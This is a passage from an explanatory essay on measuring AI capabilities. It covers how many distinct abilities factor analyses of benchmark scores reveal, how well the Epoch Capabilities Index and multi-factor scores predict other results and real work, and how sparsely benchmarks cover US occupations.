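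A factor analysis may not preserve such a distinction. In the self-regulation study, a factor for agreeableness appeared only if the researchers included a particular Big Five survey. If only one benchmark tests whether a model asks for help when it should, dropping that benchmark could remove the ability from the taxonomy, even if the ability matters a great deal at work.

### Twenty-nine benchmarks and 923 occupations

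A narrow test can only help if somebody has written it. In October 2026, the AI company Mercor published a map of which American jobs have benchmarks. The map uses O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides the workforce into 923 occupations and lists 18,797 tasks within them. One task for lawyers is to supervise legal assistants.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses 29 benchmarks that test AI models on realistic work. A language model matched each benchmark prompt to the O*NET tasks it resembled, and Mercor compared some of these matches with experts' judgements. Only 924 tasks, about 5%, had the five or more prompts needed to count as covered, and only 208 occupations had at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

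Coverage was also very uneven. At least one task met the standard in 29 of the 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but in only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Lawyers' tasks had plenty of prompts, while the tasks of legal secretaries and court clerks had hardly any.

Mercor has a commercial interest in these gaps because it sells evaluations and training data to AI labs and other companies. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced that Mercor had raised $750 million and wanted to build for "every profession". Mercor's own benchmarks are among the 29. Mercor calls the results provisional and acknowledges that its choices make coverage look lower than it is. It left out many benchmarks, limited the number for each group of jobs, and excluded those on which the best models already score near the maximum.

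Researchers who don't sell Mercor's products have also found gaps in benchmark coverage. *AI Agents for Human Work* reports that benchmarks for AI agents concentrate on programming, although 92.4% of employment is in other fields. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* describes a study in which the benchmarks together covered 56.5% of work activities. That figure isn't directly comparable with Mercor's much lower 5%, because the two use different categories and standards.

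Five prompts are also far too few to measure how well a model does a task. If the model succeeds about half the time, the standard error is 22 percentage points. One hundred questions for every O*NET task would come to almost 1.9 million, and many would need replacing as models improved.

Broad constructs take far fewer tests to cover than narrow ones. In *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, the same benchmarks covered 56.5% of work activities and 85.4% of the 41 skill categories. An evaluator could measure a model on those skills and use the results to forecast its performance at jobs that have no benchmark.

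Nobody knows which of the untested jobs resemble bookkeeping, where a broad score works well, and which resemble farm returns, where it would miss most of the differences between models. But an evaluator could roughly estimate how often broad scores are good enough without testing every job. For example, they could write 100 questions for each of 50 randomly chosen O*NET tasks, only 5,000 questions in total, and compare models' results on these with their broad scores.

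## How many separate capabilities do benchmark scores reveal?

A broad score can replace dozens of benchmarks only if most of them measure the same few abilities. Researchers have been trying to count those abilities since at least 2023, using methods that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. Different studies have found one, two, three or eight abilities. Most recent studies find one factor that accounts for a very large share of the variation in scores, and researchers disagree mainly about how much other factors add.

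### From correlations to factors

Researchers usually write the factor model as

x = Lf + e

For one AI model, x is the list of its test scores, f is its level on each factor, and e is the part of each score that the factors don't explain. L is a table of loadings, the weights that connect each test to each factor. If the scores are standardised and there is only one factor, a test's loading is its correlation with the factor. A loading of 0.9 then means the factor explains 0.9², or 81%, of the variance in that test's scores.

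The model also predicts how tests correlate. If two tests share nothing except one factor, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings on it. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) compared 591 models on 12 tests. The correlations below come from that paper and involve four of the tests. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most likely continuation of a passage, and in Winogrande it chooses which of two words completes a sentence. GSM8K consists of math word problems, and the fourth test is a set of questions on algebra, statistics and econometrics.

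| | HellaSwag | Winogrande | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 0.95 | | |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.69 | |
| Algebra and statistics | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Every correlation is positive, so a single factor explains a good deal. The best-fitting loadings are about 0.84 for HellaSwag, 0.98 for Winogrande, 0.78 for GSM8K and 0.81 for algebra and statistics. But these loadings imply a correlation of only 0.82 between the two language tests and 0.63 between the two mathematics tests, well below the observed correlations. They also imply higher correlations between the language and mathematics tests than those observed.

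Two factors fit the correlations better. If the language tests depend only on a language factor and the mathematics tests only on a mathematics factor, suitable loadings reproduce all six correlations to within 0.05. This works only if the two factors correlate at about 0.75. An analyst could describe the result as two closely related abilities or as one general ability with two narrower ones beneath it, since both descriptions fit the table equally well.

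The two factors might also reflect easy and hard tests rather than language and mathematics. The median model scored about 80% on each language test, but 9% on GSM8K and 38% on algebra and statistics. Easy tests mainly separate the weak models from the rest, and hard tests mainly separate the strong ones, so differences in difficulty could produce two factors.

### Principal components and parallel analysis

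Many studies use principal components, which are weighted sums of the test scores, instead of factors. The first component captures as much of the total variance as possible, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains. A factor explains only the variance that tests share, whereas a component also includes variance specific to one test, including noise. In the four-test example, the first component captures 80% of the variance and a single factor explains 73%. Even if the four tests were unrelated, the first component would capture at least 25%.

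There are always as many components as tests, so researchers need a rule for deciding which ones to keep. In parallel analysis, they shuffle each column of the table separately, which preserves each test's scores but removes the correlations between tests. They recalculate the components and repeat this thousands of times. They keep a real component only if it is larger than 95% of the corresponding components from the shuffled tables.

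In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) split the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks into components. Each benchmark contributes one unit of variance, for a total of five. The first component captured 4.50 units, far above its threshold of 2.06. The second captured 0.35, below its threshold of 1.48, so Krakauer kept only the first.

An older method, Kaiser's rule, keeps every component that captures more than one unit. In another of Krakauer's tables, with nine models and six benchmarks, the second component captured 1.49 units. Kaiser's rule would keep it, but parallel analysis, with a threshold of 1.92, rejects it.

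*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) identifies eight skills, including instruction following and reasoning within a subject, and reports that they stay stable when the models and tasks change. According to Zhu, the study used 60 models, 44 benchmarks, Kaiser's rule and a threshold for the total variance explained. Kaiser's rule is very lenient when there are many benchmarks. With 44, a component needs only 2.3% of the variance to pass.

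Parallel analysis has the opposite weakness and can miss smaller factors. In Krakauer's table of five benchmarks, the first component left only half a unit for all the others, so the second could not have reached the threshold of 1.48 even if a second ability existed. In the four-test example, the second component captures 0.58 units and would fail too, although one factor plainly doesn't reproduce the correlations. A one-factor result from parallel analysis is therefore good evidence of one large factor but weak evidence that there are no others. Ilić and Gignac also cite research in which the method chose the wrong number of factors about a quarter of the time.

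### The early studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models' results on 27 tasks. A rule that balances fit against simplicity suggested three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word in ordinary text). Together the factors explained 82% of the variance, and they correlated with one another at only 0.22 to 0.51. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling.

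The factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common index of fit, the CFI, where researchers usually want at least 0.95. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit from such a small sample, and they found similar factors with a Bayesian method that copes better with few data points. But both analyses used the same 29 language models. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored above 3 on the reasoning factor, and no other language model scored above 1.1. These two account for almost four-fifths of the variation in reasoning scores, so the factor may largely reflect how OpenAI trained them.

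BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes, had one of the highest loadings on the reasoning factor. Ai2 later found the same connection using other methods, as did Desai and colleagues.

Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample and tested a specific theory, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. They chose their 12 tests to represent four of its abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of people. But when they fitted a general factor above the four abilities, the calculation produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis supported one factor, but neither a one-factor nor a two-factor model fitted well.

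Their final statistical model had a general factor, which explained 65.6% of the variance, and a weaker factor that combined knowledge and reading. It fitted acceptably once they allowed three pairs of similar tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained. They arrived at this model after seeing the data, so someone should check whether it holds for other AI models. The tests were also less varied than they look, because nine of the 12 came from a single benchmark, MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Scores on its law and ethics questions correlated at 0.98 with scores on its health questions, and the shared format could explain some of this correlation.

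### Recent results

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. Using parallel analysis, they kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. Zhu also kept one factor, from 96 configurations of leading models. Both studies took their scores from the same leaderboard, so their results support each other less than they seem to.

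The research group Epoch AI classified 17 benchmarks as mathematics, coding, reasoning or other. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The categories therefore capture some real differences between benchmarks, but a coding benchmark is still a good guide to how models will rank on a reasoning benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one component that captured about half the variance and a second, "Claudiness", that was on the borderline of passing parallel analysis. Models scored highly on Claudiness if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Claudiness may reflect Anthropic's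 decision to concentrate on coding agents.

Epoch AI's figure of half is much lower than the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found, but the two are hard to compare. Epoch AI used components instead of factors and a wider range of benchmarks. It also filled many gaps in its table with estimates based on similar models.

All these studies use one score for each benchmark. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed answers to individual questions, using more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. It compared six possible structures. A single general factor predicted answers it hadn't been fitted to with an AUROC of 0.90. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 0.95. Six unrelated factors with no general factor also reached 0.95, but they imply that scores on different benchmarks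 don't correlate, which is clearly false. Hardy and colleagues therefore preferred the structure with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark.

Even this structure left some correlations between questions unexplained, which violates the assumption behind standard item response theory. Grouping questions by benchmark explained only part of the pattern. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled questions randomly between benchmarks, their more flexible statistical models could still fit well. Assuming one factor per benchmark may therefore give a simple count without identifying the abilities that AI models use.

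Measurement noise matters most at the top of the leaderboard. Hardy and colleagues estimated each model's general ability after adjusting for things like who submitted it and how it was tuned. The new ranking correlated with the original at 0.86, but only one of the models in the original top 1% stayed there.

### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer argues that the general factor was strongest in the year to March 2024 and has weakened since. On five benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variance among seven models from that year, but only 77% among seven models from the following six months. Krakauer's explanation is that developers had all been building larger models and training them on more data, but then began to specialise in areas such as code or long chains of reasoning.

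Krakauer also proposes that harder benchmarks reveal dimensions that easier ones miss. The main example is GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The evidence for this is weak, because the first component's share of the variance fell almost as far without GPQA Diamond, from 92% to 80%. Across models from all periods, the share was 93% without GPQA Diamond and 90% with it.

The samples are also tiny. With seven models and five unrelated tests, the first component would explain more than 58% of the variance about one time in twenty by chance. It explained 64% for the four models released after September 2024 that had taken all four older benchmarks, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to test whether a second dimension is real.

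After removing the general component, Krakauer found that most pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively, and concluded that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But removing that component makes negative correlations almost inevitable. It was close to an average of the five scores, and subtracting the average from each score leaves remainders that add up to zero, so when some are positive, others must be negative. Five remainders that vary equally will correlate at −0.25 on average even if there are no trade-offs, and Krakauer's correlations averaged −0.24.

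The differences between pairs are more informative than the average. The remainders for MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59, and those for GSM8K and HumanEval, a coding benchmark, at 0.53. This suggests that the remainders may contain more than noise, although parallel analysis couldn't confirm it.

### Why studies disagree

The choice of models can reverse the correlation between two benchmarks. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) compared MATH with MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Scores on the two correlated at about 0.5 across all 4,576 models, but at −0.64 among 188 models with more detailed results available. An analyst would probably infer one ability from the full set but two conflicting abilities from the smaller one.

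Much of the reversal comes from the mix of model sizes. Large models tend to beat small ones on both benchmarks, so a sample with a wide range of sizes will usually show a positive correlation. Size can't fully explain the reversal, because the negative correlation among the 188 models hardly changed when Sha and Zhao adjusted for size. They suspect that how those models were selected or trained also matters.

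Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are modified versions of a few base models. A hundred variants of one model will have similar strengths and weaknesses, so they provide less evidence than a hundred models built separately.

The correlation between two tests also depends on how widely the models range in ability. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.64 only because both depend on a general ability. If an analyst drops the weakest and strongest models, so that the standard deviation of general ability halves, the correlation falls to 0.31, even though the tests and the remaining models are unchanged.

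Samples of models released over many years span a very wide range of ability. Epoch AI mentions one benchmark with results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank those two in the same order. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from each benchmark, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu likewise found that the leading factor tracked models' release dates.

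Model size has a similar effect, and Kearns argues that factors are often proxies for it. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, general ability had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of parameters. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rose steadily with size, but the factor specific to following precise instructions did not.

Which models to sample depends on the purpose of the analysis. Someone studying ten years of AI progress needs a wide range of models, while an accountant choosing between this year's best models should look at how those models differ. A general factor estimated from a wider sample may exaggerate how well one score can distinguish between them.

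Sha and Zhao give some evidence of this. They calculate an effective number of dimensions,

(sum of the components' variances)² / sum of their squared variances

which equals 1 if one component captures everything and 6 if six components capture equal amounts. For the four-test example it is about 1.5. For the leaderboard's six benchmarks it was 1.7. Sha and Zhao then sorted the models by average score and repeated the calculation for groups of 500. The result was 2.65 for the weakest models, 1.40 for fairly strong ones and 2.52 for the strongest. Benchmarks therefore disagreed more about the strongest models than about those just below them.

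A benchmark that is too easy or too hard can fail to reveal an ability, because when every model scores close to 100% or close to zero, the scores differ too little to correlate with anything else. A set of benchmarks with a narrow range of difficulty may therefore miss abilities that easier or harder versions of the same tasks would reveal.

Factor analysis also can't find an ability that none of the tests require. Ilić and Gignac had no tests of spatial ability and note that this may have inflated their general factor. BenchMIRT could find a safety dimension only because Ai2 had included safety benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a visual test that involved completing a pattern of shapes. Scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, but the result is a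 good reason to test more models on visual tasks.

A benchmark that covers more subjects doesn't necessarily measure more abilities. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, covers 14 subjects from biology to economics, but Sha and Zhao found that its subject scores behaved almost like one dimension. BigCodeBench tests only practical coding, yet its questions had about eight statistically significant dimensions, two or three of which appeared reliable when Sha and Zhao split the models into random halves. They think the logical structure of the tasks matters more than the topic.

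### Does one factor mean one capability?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and have argued about its cause for more than a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman explained it by proposing a general intelligence, *g*, which he thought of as a kind of mental energy.

Krakauer separates two meanings of *g*. Psychometric *g* is the largest component in a set of test scores, and hardly anyone disputes that it exists. Different sets of human tests produce versions of it that correlate above 0.95. Psychological *g* is a single mental capacity that causes test scores to correlate, and many psychologists doubt that it exists.

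In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores could correlate without a general factor. Suppose there are 100 small, independent skills, and each test depends equally on 70 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 49 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 49/70, or 0.70. With 12 such tests, the largest component would capture more than 70% of the variance, although only one or two of the 100 skills would probably affect every test. This correlation and share of variance are close to what Ilić and Gignac found in language models.

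Other psychologists think abilities help one another to develop. A child who reads well learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. The child's scores on reading and vocabulary tests then rise together, even if the two abilities began as separate.

Language models' scores on different benchmarks may also rise together because developers train the models on much of the same internet text, and because later models tend to have more of everything that improves scores. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want models that are good at everything. Benchmark scores could look almost the same in both worlds.

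The difference matters for tasks without a benchmark, such as tax returns for farmers. In the deep world, a model with a higher general score should usually be better at these returns, even if nobody trained it on them. In the contingent world, it would be better only if its developer had also worked on farm tax or something very similar.

Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agents doesn't seem to have made its models equally exceptional at mathematics. Similarly, Hardy and colleagues found that models set up for chat followed precise instructions much better than other models of the same general ability, but had no higher general ability themselves. These comparisons are between finished models, which may differ in many other ways.

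Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that weren't in their training data, and checking whether the results follow the general component. It adds that outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Developers could run a more direct test by training a copy of a model on additional mathematics and nothing else, then comparing it with the original on tax returns, coding and reading comprehension.

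## How well do one or a few statistical scores predict other results?

A score can predict well even if nobody knows whether it reflects one ability or several that improve together. Researchers test how well scores predict by hiding some results, predicting them from the rest and measuring the errors. They have tried this with a single index, with a few factors and with model size alone. A single number predicts well when models differ widely in ability, but it helps much less in choosing between the best models released in the same month.

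### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best models soon score close to 100% on most benchmarks, so researchers keep replacing old tests with harder ones. As a result, old and new models often have no test in common. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) puts them on one scale anyway. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

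score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or discrimination. This is the two-parameter formula from item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

For example, Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. If the difficulty were 0, both models would score at least 99%, so the benchmark would be of little use for comparing them.

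A computer estimates all these numbers together. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores. The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It predicts all the scores, then repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the squared differences between the predicted and actual scores. A small penalty discourages extreme values.

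Models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to compare scores across tests. Suppose model A scores 90% on an old test and 30% on a newer one, while model B has taken only the newer test and scores 60%. The formula would estimate that B is more capable than A and predict that B would score above 90% on the old test.

The scale also needs a fixed point, because adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of Winogrande, the sentence-completion test, at 0 and its slope at 1. Epoch AI uses a different scale for the published index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

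The index depends on which benchmarks go into it. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would count it twice. To see how much the selection matters, Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and recalculated the pace of AI progress 100 times. The median was 0.54 units of capability a year, close to the 0.55 they got from the full set, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64.

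### How accurate are the index's predictions?

In one check, Ho and colleagues divided the data into ten parts and predicted each part from the other nine (ten-fold cross-validation). The predictions explained 86% of the variance in scores, with a typical error of about ten percentage points.

This test involved filling gaps in a table, so the predictions could use other scores for the same models and benchmarks. A new benchmark has no estimated difficulty or slope, so the index can't predict any model's score on it until some other models have been tested. For example, an accountant would have to test several models on tax returns before the index could predict how the rest would do.

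Some of the errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component reflects much the same specialisation.

Time horizons are a harder target because they are a different kind of result. A model's time horizon is how long a task can take people before the model's success rate falls below a set level. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates time horizons using mostly software tasks. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of time horizon for about 60% of the models in METR's data, and used the rest to check the line.

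The index explained 85% of the variance in log time horizons. On the fitted line, a rise of 0.55 in capability, about a year's progress, corresponds to a time horizon 7.6 times as long.

Most single benchmarks predicted worse than the index. Ho and colleagues could test only 18 of the 38 benchmarks, because the other 20 had fewer than five models in common with METR's data. The median for those 18 was 62% of the variance explained, and GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, explained 75%. Six benchmarks beat the index, but none had more than 13 models, about half as many as the index had. FrontierMath, for instance, explained 97% of the variance among about ten models. SWE-bench Verified predicted worse than guessing the average, which is surprising for a coding benchmark. The small samples probably distorted several of these comparisons.

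The index therefore predicts time horizons better than a typical single benchmark does, and for more models. But scores on ten benchmarks, used together, might predict them better than the index does. Capabilities and time horizons have also both risen steadily, so a model's release date alone would probably predict its time horizon fairly well.

Models with similar capabilities are much harder to distinguish. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of one another. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a difference of 0.2 units changes the predicted score by at most ten percentage points, which is no more than the typical error.

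### Four axes instead of one

In 2026, researchers extended the index by giving each model four ability scores and adding groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. A single scale can't reproduce the results of both people and models, because most people do very well on abstract visual puzzles and badly on specialist science questions, while many AI models do the reverse.

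The new formula combines the four abilities in the same way as Ai2's method combined safety and reasoning. The researchers named the four abilities fluid intelligence (mainly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks such as software projects) and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests).

The researchers had only 6% of the possible scores, and the program found different axes when they ran it again. The runs agreed only after the researchers added the assumptions that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything and that a new version of a model usually improves on the last.

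The researchers compared the versions by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities each one assigned to scores that weren't used to fit it. A higher total means better predictions. The total with four axes was about 1,000 higher than with one (standard error 33) and about 190 higher than with three. The assumption about new versions of models raised the total by about 100, while the assumption about experts made almost no difference on its own.

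More axes clearly improved these predictions, but some of the gain must come from including people, because a single scale fits people and models together especially badly. The gain could be much smaller when four axes are used to compare only AI models.

### Predicting strong models from weaker ones

In 2024, Ruan and colleagues published a method for extrapolating from weaker models to stronger ones. They reduced models' scores on seven benchmarks to three principal components and fitted an S-shaped curve linking the components to performance on a new task. This let them forecast, among other things, how well models would do as agents.

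Kearns compared this approach with two others, using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The benchmark collects tasks on which early language models did worse than the average person, such as detecting sarcasm or following logical arguments. Kearns hid one subtask at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted a regression from those capabilities to scores on the hidden subtask, using the lowest-scoring 80% of models, and used it to predict the scores of the top 20%.

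The three predictors were model size alone, five principal components (following Ruan and colleagues), and Kearns's own "structured capabilities", which are five factors that rise with model size. Before estimating these factors, Kearns transformed the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship between capability and performance.

The figures below are mean squared errors, so lower is better. They use this transformed scale, where a rise from 90% to 98% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 60%. The last column leaves out the "Temporal sequences" subtask, in which the model has to work out when a person could have visited a place, given what they did that day.

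| Predictor | All 19 subtasks | Without "Temporal sequences" |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 | 0.894 |
| Principal components | 1.473 | 0.995 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 | 2.354 |

Both sets of capability estimates predicted results better than model size did on every subtask. This is good evidence that benchmark scores contain useful information beyond model size.

The evidence that structured capabilities are better than principal components is much weaker. Structured capabilities had the lower error on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but "Temporal sequences" alone accounts for about 70% of the gap between the two averages. Kearns found the gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). That test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated, although both methods predicted the same subtasks. Comparing the errors subtask by subtask gives a p-value of about 0.18, which still isn't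 significant.

Even if the gap is real, the structured capabilities may have an advantage only because the scores were transformed. Kearns calculated the factors from transformed scores but the principal components from untransformed ones. Calculating the components from transformed scores as well would show how much of the gap comes from the transformation.

In an ordinary factor analysis of the 19 subtasks, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance. In the version that explicitly includes model size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the ordinary analysis was largely a proxy for model size, and that it disappears once size is included.

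But Kearns also fitted a version with the transformation but without the size term. Its three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, and they affected the subtasks in similar ways. The transformation may therefore have separated the factors, with the size term contributing little. All three large structured factors still rose with model size.

The experiment doesn't directly test whether fewer constructs predict better, because both methods used five numbers per model. However, the components may have worked more like a single number. When Kearns examined one hidden subtask, naming shapes from drawing code, only the first component was clearly related to the scores.

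### Two tests that disagree about economic benchmarks

Zhu used a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026 to ask whether benchmarks of paid work measure anything that other benchmarks miss. The snapshot covered 548 model configurations, which can include the same model at several levels of reasoning effort. Of these, 421 had enough scores to keep, and 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

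Four of the twelve were economic benchmarks. GDPval consists of professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests whether models can complete work by typing commands into a computer, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test how well they use tools to serve customers. The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific problems, coding, long documents and following instructions.

Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds before capturing the data, the second of which had two parts.

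| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One factor dominates | Over 50% of shared variance | Met: 74.5% |
| 2a. That factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it | Met: 50.5% |
| 2b. Adjusting for date weakens it | Its share falls by at least 15 points | Missed: 14.9 points |
| 3. Economic benchmarks form their own factor after the adjustment | A separate factor passes parallel analysis | Missed: only one factor passed |
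| 4. Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | The 95% interval for the gain is above zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Met with linear methods |

The 74.5% in the table refers only to shared variance. The first principal component captured 79.4% of the total variance.

Hypothesis 2b failed by 0.1 points, and the estimate was very uncertain (95% interval −5.3 to 32.7 points). When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points, enough to pass. Hypothesis 3 failed more clearly, although the economic benchmarks grouped together when Zhu extracted three factors anyway.

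For hypothesis 4, the simplest index, an average of the eleven benchmarks that Zhu hadn't hidden, explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden economic scores. Release date and model size explained 46%. Three factors explained 80.8% and made the typical error about 9% smaller than the average did. They reduced squared error on standardised scores by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. Predictions clearly improved for GDPval, Terminal-Bench and τ³-Banking, but the result for τ²-Bench was uncertain.

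How well a single score predicts depends on which score is used. The plain average explained 77% of the variance, but the first of the three factors explained only 11% when Zhu used it alone. Any single index therefore needs its own test of how well it predicts, even if a factor analysis has found one dominant factor.

The decision-tree methods predicted better from the average than from three factors. But even with the average, they were less accurate than the linear methods, and 96 configurations give them little data to learn from. Zhu's preference for the linear results is therefore reasonable, but the plan hadn't specified which method to use.

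The structural test (hypothesis 3) and the predictive test (hypothesis 4) had different standards, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. To pass parallel analysis on the original scores, a second component had to capture more than 1.57 units of variance, and it captured only 0.91. The predictive test required only an improvement of any size that was unlikely to be due to chance. A weak second ability could easily fail the structural test and pass the predictive one.

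Passing the predictive test doesn't show that economic benchmarks measure a separate ability. Three factors also predicted seven of the eight other benchmarks better than the average did, so the extra information wasn't specific to paid work. When predicting each economic benchmark, Zhu also kept the other three among the predictors, and hiding all four at once would have been a stricter test.

Zhu repeated the predictions with different numbers of factors. The gain over the average was 0.021 with two factors, 0.037 with three, 0.058 with four and 0.059 with five. By this measure, a few factors predict better than the average alone, but a fifth adds almost nothing. None of Zhu's predictors used the eleven scores separately, so we can't tell from this study whether four factors would predict better or worse than the full list of benchmarks.

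### The index and real work

Most of these studies use benchmarks to predict other benchmarks. Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

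Epoch AI's index would have predicted a close result, since GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). A gap of two points means little, because a model's score can change even if its own data hasn't. Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index when new results arrive, and Mantell and Stewart, for instance, give Fable 5.1 a score of 166.

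A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the next versions of both models. They were roughly tied for the highest score on the index, but this time Claude Fable 5.2 did much better at Epoch AI's work, averaging 17 percentage points more than GPT-6.2 Astra's 65%. No model met the standard for employees on any of the tasks.

An employer who relied on the index would have expected little difference between the two models. This is a weakness of predicting from a single score, because people often have to choose between leading models with similar scores.

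The choice of tasks also affects which model ranks first. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including finance, law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra, which lost in Epoch AI's evaluation, ranked first overall, although they thought it was bad at software engineering.

One remedy is to use separate indices for different kinds of work, as Epoch AI now does for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on the general index but behind it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. A software company would probably learn more from the software engineering comparison. Epoch AI calculates a model's index for a field only if the model has scored between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field, so the approach works only where suitable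 tests already exist.

Epoch AI's test of its own work is too small to show how often the index is misleading. With 11 tasks, as in October, a few unusual ones could change the result. Suppose the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The average gap over 11 tasks would be uncertain by about 17 points either way, so a measured gap of 17 points could reflect almost no real difference. With 100 tasks, the uncertainty would fall to about five points.

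More tasks would give a better estimate of the gap between these two models, but they are only one pair, and their tasks came from a single research organisation. The October pair had similar index scores and did equally well. Researchers would need to compare many pairs of models with the same index score, in several kinds of job, to estimate how much such models typically differ at work.

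## How well do defined scales predict success on a new task?

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had almost the same score on Epoch AI's index but performed very differently on work done by Epoch's staff. A single score for each model can't explain that gap, because it contains no information about what each task requires. ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") adds this information. Zhou and colleagues released it as a preprint in March 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. A language model rates how much each item demands on 18 written scales, and the researchers place AI models on the same scales. Assessors trained on the ratings then predict which items each model will get right.

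### Rating what an item demands

Zhou and colleagues based their scales on Hernández-Orallo and Vold's list of 14 abilities. They kept seven that apply to text and split some of them to make 11, then added five kinds of knowledge and two features that make an item harder without requiring more of any ability.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | Attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
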